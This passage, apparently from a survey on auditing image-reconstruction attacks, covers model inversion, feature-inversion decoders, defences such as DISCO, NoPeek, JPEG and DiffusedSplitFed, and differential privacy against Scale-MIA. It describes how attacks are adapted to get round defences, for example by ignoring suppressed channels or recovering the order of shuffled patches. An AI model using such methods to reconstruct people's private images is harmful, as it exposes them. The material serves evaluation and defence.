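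Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a similar result from a reanalysis they both worked on, which tested images reconstructed from brain activity. The method predicted CLIP features from brain scans and produced images to fit them. The reconstructions matched the right image rather than a random alternative about 75% of the time when compared by CLIP features, but little more often than chance when compared by pixels.

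### False successes in model inversion

A different network can also be a poor judge if its training resembles that of the attacked network. Ho, Koh and colleagues examined this in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) for class-level model inversion, which starts from a person's label. Researchers usually measure success with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. Ho and colleagues instead gave Gemini 2.0, a vision-language model, each reconstructed image with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same individual or, for dogs, the same breed.

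These are four of their 27 set-ups:

| Private photographs | Attacker's images | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub faces | FFHQ faces | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| FaceScrub faces | MetFaces, faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| CelebA faces | Other CelebA faces | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Stanford Dogs | AFHQ animals | 82.0% | 74.6% |

To find out why the second classifier accepted so many failures, Ho and colleagues tested it on the reconstructions that didn't show the right person and an equal number of ordinary photographs of strangers. In one test, it assigned 89.0% of the failed reconstructions to the target, but only 0.9% of the strangers' photographs. The attack had evidently produced patterns that both classifiers respond to but that don't look like the person. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show extreme cases in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that reconstruct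 training data. These images look like random noise, but a separate classifier assigns them to the target class with over 90% confidence.

Gemini 2.0 also makes mistakes. On real photographs, Ho and colleagues found that it answered "yes" for 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching pairs. If the error rates are similar for reconstructions, the true figure in the first row is about 27%. The 1.6% in the second row is below the 4.4% for non-matching pairs, so it is not evidence of a leak.

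White-box feature inversion has the same weakness, because it also adjusts an image to get a desired output from a fixed network. A decoder trained on stored pairs doesn't use the encoder's gradients, so it should be less prone to this. But a good LPIPS score is weaker evidence if the decoder's training loss includes LPIPS, as FIA-Flow's does.

### Human judges and vision-language models

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested whether the usual measures agree with human judgement. They attacked 14 classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. For each reconstruction, five annotators tried to choose the class from a list of 20. Sun and colleagues then ranked the classifiers by how many reconstructions people recognised, and compared this ranking with the one each measure gave.

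Kendall's τ measures how closely each metric's ranking of classifiers by leakage matched the annotators' ranking. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.29 for SSIM, 0.40 for LPIPS and 0.56 for FID. A τ of 0.29 means that SSIM matched the annotators' judgment of which of two classifiers leaked more in only about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Using a classifier with 82% accuracy on ordinary test images as the metric gave a higher τ of 0.70, but using one with 65% accuracy gave only 0.50.

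Sun and colleagues also trained their own measure, SemSim, on the annotations. Its loss for an original x, a recognisable reconstruction x⁺ and an unrecognisable one x⁻ is

max{d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α, 0}

where d is the distance between the network's features for two images. The loss is zero once the recognisable version is closer to the original by at least the margin α. SemSim agreed with people much better than the existing measures did, including on datasets and attacks that it hadn't seen in training.

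These results concern blur and noise more than invented detail. The attacks reconstructed images from gradients. On CIFAR-100, annotators only had to name the class, so a generative decoder could pass the test by showing the right kind of animal with the wrong markings. For faces and dog breeds, annotators compared the reconstruction with the original, and Sun and colleagues included some mismatched pairs to limit bias.

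Vision-language models are cheaper than annotators, but their scores also need a baseline. Besides checking for the same main object, Ren and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the original and the reconstruction, then scored how similar the descriptions were in meaning. On the last group of ResNet-50, FIA-Flow scored 0.902, and the highest score in any of the main tests was 0.929. But Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search scored 0.860, although ResNet-50 recognised none of its pictures and only 3% had the same main object. A score of 0.902 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the content leaked. Scoring descriptions of unrelated photographs would provide a baseline.

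Wen and colleagues found that judging reconstructions with a vision-language model could reverse the ranking given by other measures. They attacked face classifiers trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 images, then asked GPT-4o which of six reconstructions looked most like the target. For an attack called Revealer, GPT-4o picked the version from the smallest training set for 349 of 1,000 faces and the one from the largest for only 54, but the largest set scored better on both FID and PSNR. The PSNR result may partly be an artefact, because they compared each reconstruction with the closest training image of its class, and a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance.

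### Controls for the image prior

The most direct control is to give the decoder the wrong features. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) applied this control to a method that turns brain scans into features and passes them to a diffusion model. The method's developers had generated five pictures per scan and presented the one most similar to the true image. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values at each measuring point across the test scans, which destroyed the link between scan and image. They still got convincing reconstructions when they generated five pictures per scan and selected one in the same way.

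The test images fell into about 40 groups, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis. If all the groups were equally common, a random picture would match the right group 2.5% of the time, and at least one of five random pictures would match it 12% of the time. A gallery of the best results could therefore look impressive even if the pictures contained no information from the brain. Wen and colleagues allow an attacker to generate extra pictures and choose among them, but only if the choice uses no information about the targets.

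To test a feature decoder, an auditor can give it the features of a different photograph and score the output against the original. To show a real leak, the output from the original's own features must score higher. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, describes a stricter test used for a method called MIRAGE. Human judges chose between the real reconstruction and alternatives decoded from random brain patterns. Because the alternatives benefited from the image prior as much as the real reconstruction did, the judges couldn't choose correctly on realism alone.

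The nearest auxiliary image is another baseline. Shirakawa and colleagues found training images that closely resembled the test images in content and layout, so a method could do well by returning a training image. When they removed a whole group of images from training, often none of the predicted features matched that group. Yet a common test, which checks whether a prediction is closer to the true image than to one random alternative, often still gave results above chance. With 8,859 training images as alternatives, the predicted CLIP features were closest to the true image almost 0% of the time.

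Comparing a reconstruction with an average or typical image of its class can show whether the decoder recovered more than the label. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) made a similar comparison for private facts, testing attacks on a model against imputation, which guesses a missing fact from other known facts without using the model. Imputation was more accurate than several attacks and about as accurate as the best black-box one. *SoK* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how much an attack improves on such a baseline.

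A control can also expose the opposite error, where the decoder misses detail that the features contain. Shirakawa and colleagues gave the image generators the target image's true features instead of features predicted from a brain scan. The resulting pictures had similar content but were visibly different from the target, so even a perfect scan would not have produced a faithful copy. The equivalent control for a decoder built on a pretrained autoencoder is to run the original image through the autoencoder alone and see which details disappear.

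An auditor can also plant a detail and check whether an attack recovers it. Wen and colleagues added a black square to the corner of some training photographs, and two attacks on the trained model clearly reproduced it. Another attack, which used a trained decoder, did not reproduce it, even though its auxiliary images included the square. In feature inversion, an auditor could add a mark to a random half of the test photographs and check whether it appears only in the reconstructions of those photographs.

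Finally, the auditor can ask whether the features reveal a specific fact, such as who the person is or what a sign says. The total amount of leaked information isn't enough to answer that. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), an attack reconstructed six handwritten digits at several fixed levels of leakage. With 8 bits, most of the digits were wrong, although identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. With 30 bits, all six were right.

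### Hair colour and a scar

Generating several images from the same features helps separate the details the features determine from those they leave open. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) used a diffusion model in this way to study what image information an encoder kept in a vector of 2,048 numbers.

Suppose an auditor draws 20 pictures from the leaked features of one portrait, and one picture each from the features of 20 other people:

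| Detail | Same portrait | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Open eyes | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Scar on the cheek | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The features almost certainly contain information about the dark hair, because it is much more common in pictures of this person. The open eyes may come entirely from the prior, since nearly everyone's eyes are open in portraits. To test this, the auditor would need portraits of people with closed eyes.

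The scar appears in one of the 20 pictures, no more often than in pictures of other people, so nothing suggests that it came from the features. An attacker who sampled only that picture couldn't tell this, because the scar looks as sharp as the hair. The other 19 pictures don't show that the person has no scar, because if the encoder discards scars, the decoder will add them at the usual rate whether or not the person has one.

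This test needs a decoder whose pictures vary in the details that the features leave uncertain. FIA-Flow returns the same picture every time, so running it again would add no information. A random decoder can also vary too little, for example if it has learned to give dark hair to everyone with a certain skin tone. The auditor should therefore check the decoder on portraits where the hair color is known, and count how often the hair really is dark when all 20 pictures show dark hair. Perera and colleagues generated five pictures for each set of features, but they reported only average scores, which don't show which details the five pictures shared.

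### Harm from right and wrong guesses

Invented detail makes a leak look larger than it is. Ho and colleagues conclude that it has led researchers to overstate the threat from model inversion. Engineers who rely on these overstated estimates may give up accuracy for protection they don't need.

However, a correct guess can harm the person in the picture even if the decoder supplied much of the detail. *CapRecover* (2025) connects leaked features directly to a language model, which describes the image without reconstructing it. A caption that places someone in a hospital bed could still do damage. But if the attacker could have made the same guess without the features, protecting the features would not have prevented the harm.

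A decoder's wrong guesses can harm other people. Suppose leaked features determine a car's colour and model and five of the seven characters on its number plate. The decoder invents the other two, each from 36 letters and digits. The plate looks sharp and complete, but if every combination is equally likely, it has only a 1 in 1,296 chance of being right. Anyone who trusts it will probably trace the wrong car, and that car's owner may come under suspicion. But the five correct characters leave at most 1,296 possible plates, and the colour and model may narrow these to a handful, so the picture could still lead to the right owner.

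## Defences and how they hold against stronger decoders

An engineer who wants to keep split inference but prevent such reconstructions can change the features before they leave the device. The server still has to do its task with the changed features, so a defence usually reduces accuracy somewhat. This loss is easy to measure, but protection is harder to assess because the result depends on the decoder used in the test.

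### What each defence changes

The simplest defence adds random noise, so the device sends z + n instead of z. The noise hides private details, but also details the server needs. *DiffusedSplitFed* reports the resulting loss of accuracy for networks that outline regions in medical images. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover. On photographs of skin lesions, the score was 0.887 without a defence. When the features were clipped to limit their size and noise was added, it was 0.797 with noise of standard deviation 0.005 and 0.667 with noise of 0.3. Clipping probably caused much of the first drop, since noise of 0.005 is small. On embryo images, the same increase in noise cut the score from 0.862 to 0.286.

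NoPeek retrains the encoder so that its features depend less on the pixels. As Lei and colleagues describe it, training minimises

task loss + ρ · dCor(E(x), x)

where dCor is the distance correlation. It measures whether pictures that are far apart in pixel values also have features that are far apart, and it is zero if features and pixels are independent. The number ρ sets how much privacy counts against accuracy.

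DISCO suppresses some of the feature channels. A small extra network chooses the channels for each picture, and trains against a simulated decoder D. With z′ as the remaining features, the extra network minimises

ρ · task loss − ‖x − D(z′)‖

while D learns to make the reconstruction error as small as possible. Other defences use the same contest to train the encoder's own weights, without removing channels.

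Lei and colleagues applied both defences to the last layer of CLIP and DINOv2 and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

| Defence | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| DISCO, 10% of channels | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| DISCO, 50% of channels | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| NoPeek, ρ = 1 | 79.3% | 83.4% |
| NoPeek, ρ = 5 | 77.9% | 83.2% |

Compression can also protect an image, although its purpose is to save bandwidth. JPEG rounds the strengths of the wave patterns that make up each small block of a grid. Coarse rounding turns many different feature maps into the same file, so no decoder can tell them apart. Perera and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, from 86.4%, at a very low JPEG quality setting of 3.

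Xia and colleagues use their error bound to set a training goal, which is to raise the conditional entropy. Besides adding noise, they group the features into clusters, ideally one per class, and penalise clusters that are wide compared with the noise. If a cluster's standard deviation in one direction is three times that of the noise, the penalty is ½ · log(10), or 1.15. If training shrinks the cluster to the width of the noise, the penalty falls to ½ · log(2), or 0.35. For a picture with one value and one feature, that reduction multiplies the proved minimum error by five.

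The server can still distinguish the classes if the cluster centres stay far enough apart. Xia and colleagues add the penalty to existing defences and report average gains in robustness of 12.9% to 48.2%, without losing accuracy. They also mention cryptographic methods, which let a server compute on encrypted features but need too much computation for large datasets.

### One defence, several verdicts

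Perera and colleagues tested two of these changes on ConvNeXt with weak and strong decoders. They trained every decoder on the altered features, so a mismatch between training and test features can't explain the differences. DISCO lowered accuracy by 2.0 points in this test. The segmentation score again measures how well objects in the reconstruction match those in the original.

| Decoder | Segmentation: original features | DISCO | Heavy JPEG | LPIPS: original features | DISCO | Heavy JPEG |
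|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO | 11.7% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| FIA-Align | 29.4% | 22.0% | 7.4% | 0.431 | 0.509 | 0.645 |
| FeatInv | 52.7% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 0.346 | 0.462 | 0.536 |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 62.7% | 55.0% | 34.2% | 0.201 | 0.260 | 0.364 |
| FUN and FIT | 65.9% | 60.2% | 37.7% | 0.171 | 0.227 | 0.353 |

Testing DISCO only with DO, the simplest decoder, could make the defence look stronger than it is. DO's score fell by more than half, to 4.8%, which might suggest that little of the picture was left. From the same features, FUN and FIT reached 60.2%, losing only 9% of their original score. The drops were similar in percentage points, 6.9 for DO and 5.7 for FUN and FIT, but DO's was proportionally much larger because its original score was so low.

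Heavy JPEG protected the pictures better than DISCO and reduced accuracy by less than half as much. This comparison covers only one setting of each defence on one encoder, so it may not hold more generally. JPEG lowered even the best decoder's score by 28 points, to 37.7%, which shows that it removed information the decoder needed. That score was still more than three times what DO achieved on undefended features.

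Selecting the decoder by PSNR would have been a mistake here. On the JPEG features, DO reached 17.8 dB, while FUN and FIT reached 16.8 dB.

Ren and colleagues tested two defences on the output of ResNet-50's first group of layers. One combined NoPeek with random noise, and the other was DISCO. ResNet-50 then tried to label the reconstructions:

| Attack | Correct labels: no defence | Noise and NoPeek | DISCO |
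|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deep image prior | 61.0% | 26.9% | 35.9% |
| FIA-Align | 64.3% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| FIA-Flow | 71.3% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

Both defences appear to stop pixel search completely but have only a limited effect on FIA-Flow. With noise and NoPeek, FIA-Flow's PSNR fell from 30.0 to 27.7 dB, and the share of its reconstructions with the same main object as the original fell from 70% to 55%. With DISCO, that share fell to 45%.

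The main paper doesn't report how much either defence reduces accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether stronger settings would have kept accuracy acceptable. It also doesn't report whether Ren and colleagues retrained FIA-Flow on the defended features. If they didn't, retraining would probably improve FIA-Flow's results.

### Confusing one decoder without removing information

In the earlier example of a pixel that depends on two on-off features, a linear decoder learned nothing about the pixel, but a small network recovered it exactly. Training an encoder against a simulated linear decoder could produce this same encoding, which would get the best possible privacy score while keeping all the information about the pixel.

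An encoder trained against a simulated decoder is trained to make that decoder fail, which it can do by removing information or by rearranging it. Rearranging often reduces accuracy less, because the server can learn the new arrangement. Training can therefore raise the simulated decoder's error without raising the lowest error any decoder could achieve.

The simulated decoder is also usually weaker than a real attacker's. It is trained on features that change throughout training, whereas an attacker can spend days training a new decoder on the finished encoder. Xia and colleagues similarly warn that estimates based on a stand-in attacker are not fully reliable.

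Lei and colleagues showed how a small change to an attack can undo much of a defence. Their diffusion search, DRAG, compares a candidate's features with the leaked ones across all channels. DISCO had suppressed half the channels, so the search wasted effort trying to match values that no longer described the picture. But suppressed channels tend to have small values, which an attacker can see. The adapted attack ignored those channels. These are the LPIPS scores at the last layer, where lower means a closer reconstruction:

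| Encoder | No defence | DISCO, original attack | DISCO, adapted attack | NoPeek, ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.186 | 0.745 | 0.378 | 0.384 |
| DINOv2 | 0.144 | 0.288 | 0.147 | 0.298 |

On DINOv2, the adapted attack did almost as well as it had without a defence, so DISCO gave almost no protection in return for losing about one point of accuracy. On CLIP, some protection remained. Before it was adapted, DRAG did worse on CLIP than an older GAN search, which scored 0.623. The strongest attack on undefended features is therefore not always the strongest on defended ones until it is adapted. The test used only thirty pictures, but the larger differences are hard to explain by chance.

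A trained decoder adapts by itself if the attacker retrains it on new pairs of features and images. It learns which channels still describe the picture and gives little weight to the rest.

Lei and colleagues also tried a defence that suits vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The device shuffles the patches' features before sending them, which doesn't affect a server that only predicts a label. The two simplest searches failed against this defence. But each patch's features still contain traces of its position, so the researchers trained a small classifier to guess where it belonged. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance, and its guesses were off by 2.3 grid positions on average. With the patches reordered this way, some reconstructions kept key features of the original image, even when the device had also dropped half the patches.

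### What an adaptive test requires

An adaptive test assumes the attacker knows how the defence works and has designed the attack for it. The auditor should finalise the defence first, then run auxiliary images through the protected encoder and train new decoders on the resulting pairs until their error stops falling. At least one decoder should build on a pretrained image model, since the results on ConvNeXt show how much a simple decoder can miss.

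Defences that add random noise also need to be tested on repeated transmissions. A fixed camera may send features of almost the same scene 100 times, each with new noise. Averaging them cuts the noise to a tenth of its original size, so a test on single transmissions would overstate the protection.

The auditor also needs the same decoder's result without the defence, and a measure of how much the defence reduces the classifier's accuracy. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the decoder was weak from the start, or that the defence made the classifier useless. Even with this information, comparing defences across papers is difficult because, as Wen and colleagues point out in *SoK*, researchers have not agreed on how to measure reconstruction attacks.

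### DiffusedSplitFed and its attackers

*DiffusedSplitFed*, from November 2026, meets some of these requirements. Its setting is a group of clients, such as hospitals, that train a shared network to outline regions in medical images. A server runs the middle layers, so it sees features of the patients' images. In the simplest version of the defence, the client adds noise of a random strength to the features, and a small network estimates the clean features in a single pass. The client sends this estimate, z̃. Training minimises

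segmentation loss + λ · ‖z − z̃‖²

with a second term of the same kind where the features return from the server. The added terms reward features that stay close to the originals, and no term rewards features that are hard to invert. Any protection must therefore come from detail that the noise destroys and the small network can't restore.

| Images | Outline score: no defence | With defence | Attacker's PSNR: no defence | With defence |
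|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.887 | 0.903 | 20.8 dB | 16.2 dB |
| Embryos | 0.887 | 0.898 | 20.2 dB | 17.5 dB |
| Ultrasound | 0.878 | 0.886 | 17.5 dB | 15.6 dB |

The defence did not reduce accuracy and slightly improved the outlines, whereas plain noise often made them much worse. The researchers repeated the attacks ten times and trained separate decoders on the defended and undefended features, so the drop in PSNR doesn't come from using a decoder trained on undefended features to attack defended ones.

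However, all these decoders minimised squared error. On ConvNeXt, DISCO lowered DO's PSNR by 2.9 dB, which is within the range of the drops in the table, yet FUN and FIT still recovered most objects. A drop of this size in a simple decoder's PSNR is therefore weak evidence of what a generative decoder could recover. The defence might still hold for embryo or ultrasound images, because models pretrained on web photographs may be much less helpful with them. Testing this would require training a generative decoder on such images.

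The attacks also used features from only the first round of training, when the network that removes the noise had been trained very little. As that network gets better at restoring the original features, it may also restore more of the image, so features from later rounds could leak more.

The ultrasound result is the least convincing. The attackers' PSNR fell by 1.8 dB, which would normally mean about 50% more squared error, but the reported error rose by only 7%. *DiffusedSplitFed* does not claim formal privacy, and it lists adaptive attackers and other decoder designs among the things still to test.

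### Differential privacy and Scale-MIA

Differential privacy limits how much any one image can affect what a training process releases. Take two training sets that are identical except that one also contains image x. For any outcome A,

P(A, with x) ≤ e^ε · P(A, without x) + δ

and the same holds with the two sets exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

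The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies the gradients that a device computes in training. It scales down each image's gradient if its length exceeds a limit C, adds the gradients up, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every value in the sum. An accounting method then calculates ε from the number of steps, the share of images used in each step, and σ.

This definition directly limits reconstruction. Suppose that an attacker who has not seen the update would produce an acceptable copy of x with probability at most κ. If "the attacker produces an acceptable copy" is the outcome A, the chance of success after seeing the update is at most

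e^ε · κ + δ

Balle and colleagues (2022) developed this comparison into a general theory of reconstruction, for an attacker who may know every other training image. If κ, the attacker's chance of succeeding by guesswork alone, is 1 in 1,000, the limit on the chance of reconstruction is about 0.3% for ε = 1 but 15% for ε = 5. A decoder with a better image prior can raise κ. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the attacker's prior strongly affects reconstruction under DP-SGD, and that existing bounds rely on simplified assumptions and model this effect poorly.

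Shi and colleagues tested whether DP-SGD stops Scale-MIA, their attack by a malicious server on federated learning. With batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, they obtained:

| Privacy budget | Images recovered | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 93.3% | 28.6 dB |
| ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | 92.5% | 25.2 dB |
| ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 | 91.4% | 25.2 dB |
| ε = 5, δ = 0.00001 | 91.9% | 25.1 dB |

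The squared error roughly doubled, but the server still recovered almost as many images. Shi and colleagues conclude that the attack remains accurate even with differential privacy.

The result for ε = 1 is hard to reconcile with the definition. Reaching 92.5% would require a κ of at least 34%, so the server would need to match a third of the devices' images to within the attack's 18 dB threshold before seeing any update. It seems very unlikely to do that even with a long list of prepared guesses, let alone at an average of 25 dB. The result for ε = 5 is easier to explain, since a κ of 0.6% would be enough.

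The server recovers an image's features by dividing one gradient, g · z, by another, g. Clipping multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so clipping alone does not stop the attack. It also doesn't explain how the attack survived the noise.

The noise should have stopped the attack. Suppose an image activates 512 of the 1,024 neurons that leak features, with the same error signal g at each. Since the image's whole gradient has length at most C, g can be at most C / √512, or about 0.044C. The server subtracts the values of two neighbouring neurons to isolate g, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1.4σC. With σ = 1, the noise is more than 30 times as large as the signal. For the noise to be only a tenth of the signal, σ would have to be about 0.003.

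A standard formula gives σ = 4.8 for a single release with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Randomly sampling the images allows a smaller σ, but nowhere near as small as 0.003. The similar PSNR in all three tests is another warning sign, because ε = 5 allows much less noise than ε = 1 and should have given clearly better pictures.

In describing their test, Shi and colleagues name the software library and the privacy budgets, but not σ, the clipping limit or how they did the privacy accounting. The attack most likely succeeded because the update contained far less noise than ε = 1 requires. The test shows that one implementation failed to stop the attack, but it is weak evidence that differential privacy itself fails at ε = 1. Someone would need to repeat the test and report these settings.

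Even correctly implemented DP-SGD wouldn't protect the features a device sends in split inference, because it covers only the images used in training. A device could instead apply differential privacy to each picture's features, so that any two pictures produce similar outputs, but this would also limit how well the server could tell their labels apart. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the server could classify a picture correctly at most 73% of the time if there were two equally common classes, and at most 0.3% of the time if there were 1,000. A useful classifier needs a much larger ε, which gives a much weaker privacy guarantee.

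### Tested protection and proved bounds

A proved bound covers every decoder and a test only the ones used, but both rest on assumptions:

| Evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Test with a trained decoder | Training on the defended features, and a decoder about as strong as the attacker's |
| Entropy bound (Xia and colleagues) | Random noise, features that fit the assumed clusters, and the entropy of the images |
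| Fisher information bound (Maeng and colleagues) | Random noise, a smooth encoder, and a good estimate of what the attacker already knows |
| Differential privacy | Noise that matches the clipping limit, correct accounting, and a limit on how well the attacker can guess |

These assumptions can fail unnoticed. The software may add too little noise, or the attacker may have a better image prior than the defender assumed. Attacking the finished system is therefore useful even when a proof exists. If an attack does better than the bound allows, as Scale-MIA did at ε = 1, an assumption or the implementation must be wrong.

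The proofs also don't cover several defences in use. DISCO and NoPeek add no random noise by themselves, so their entropy and Fisher bounds are zero. JPEG rounding leaves some uncertainty in every direction, so a bound above zero is possible in principle. Calculating it requires knowing how much the images that produce the same compressed file differ, which is very hard to work out for a deep encoder.
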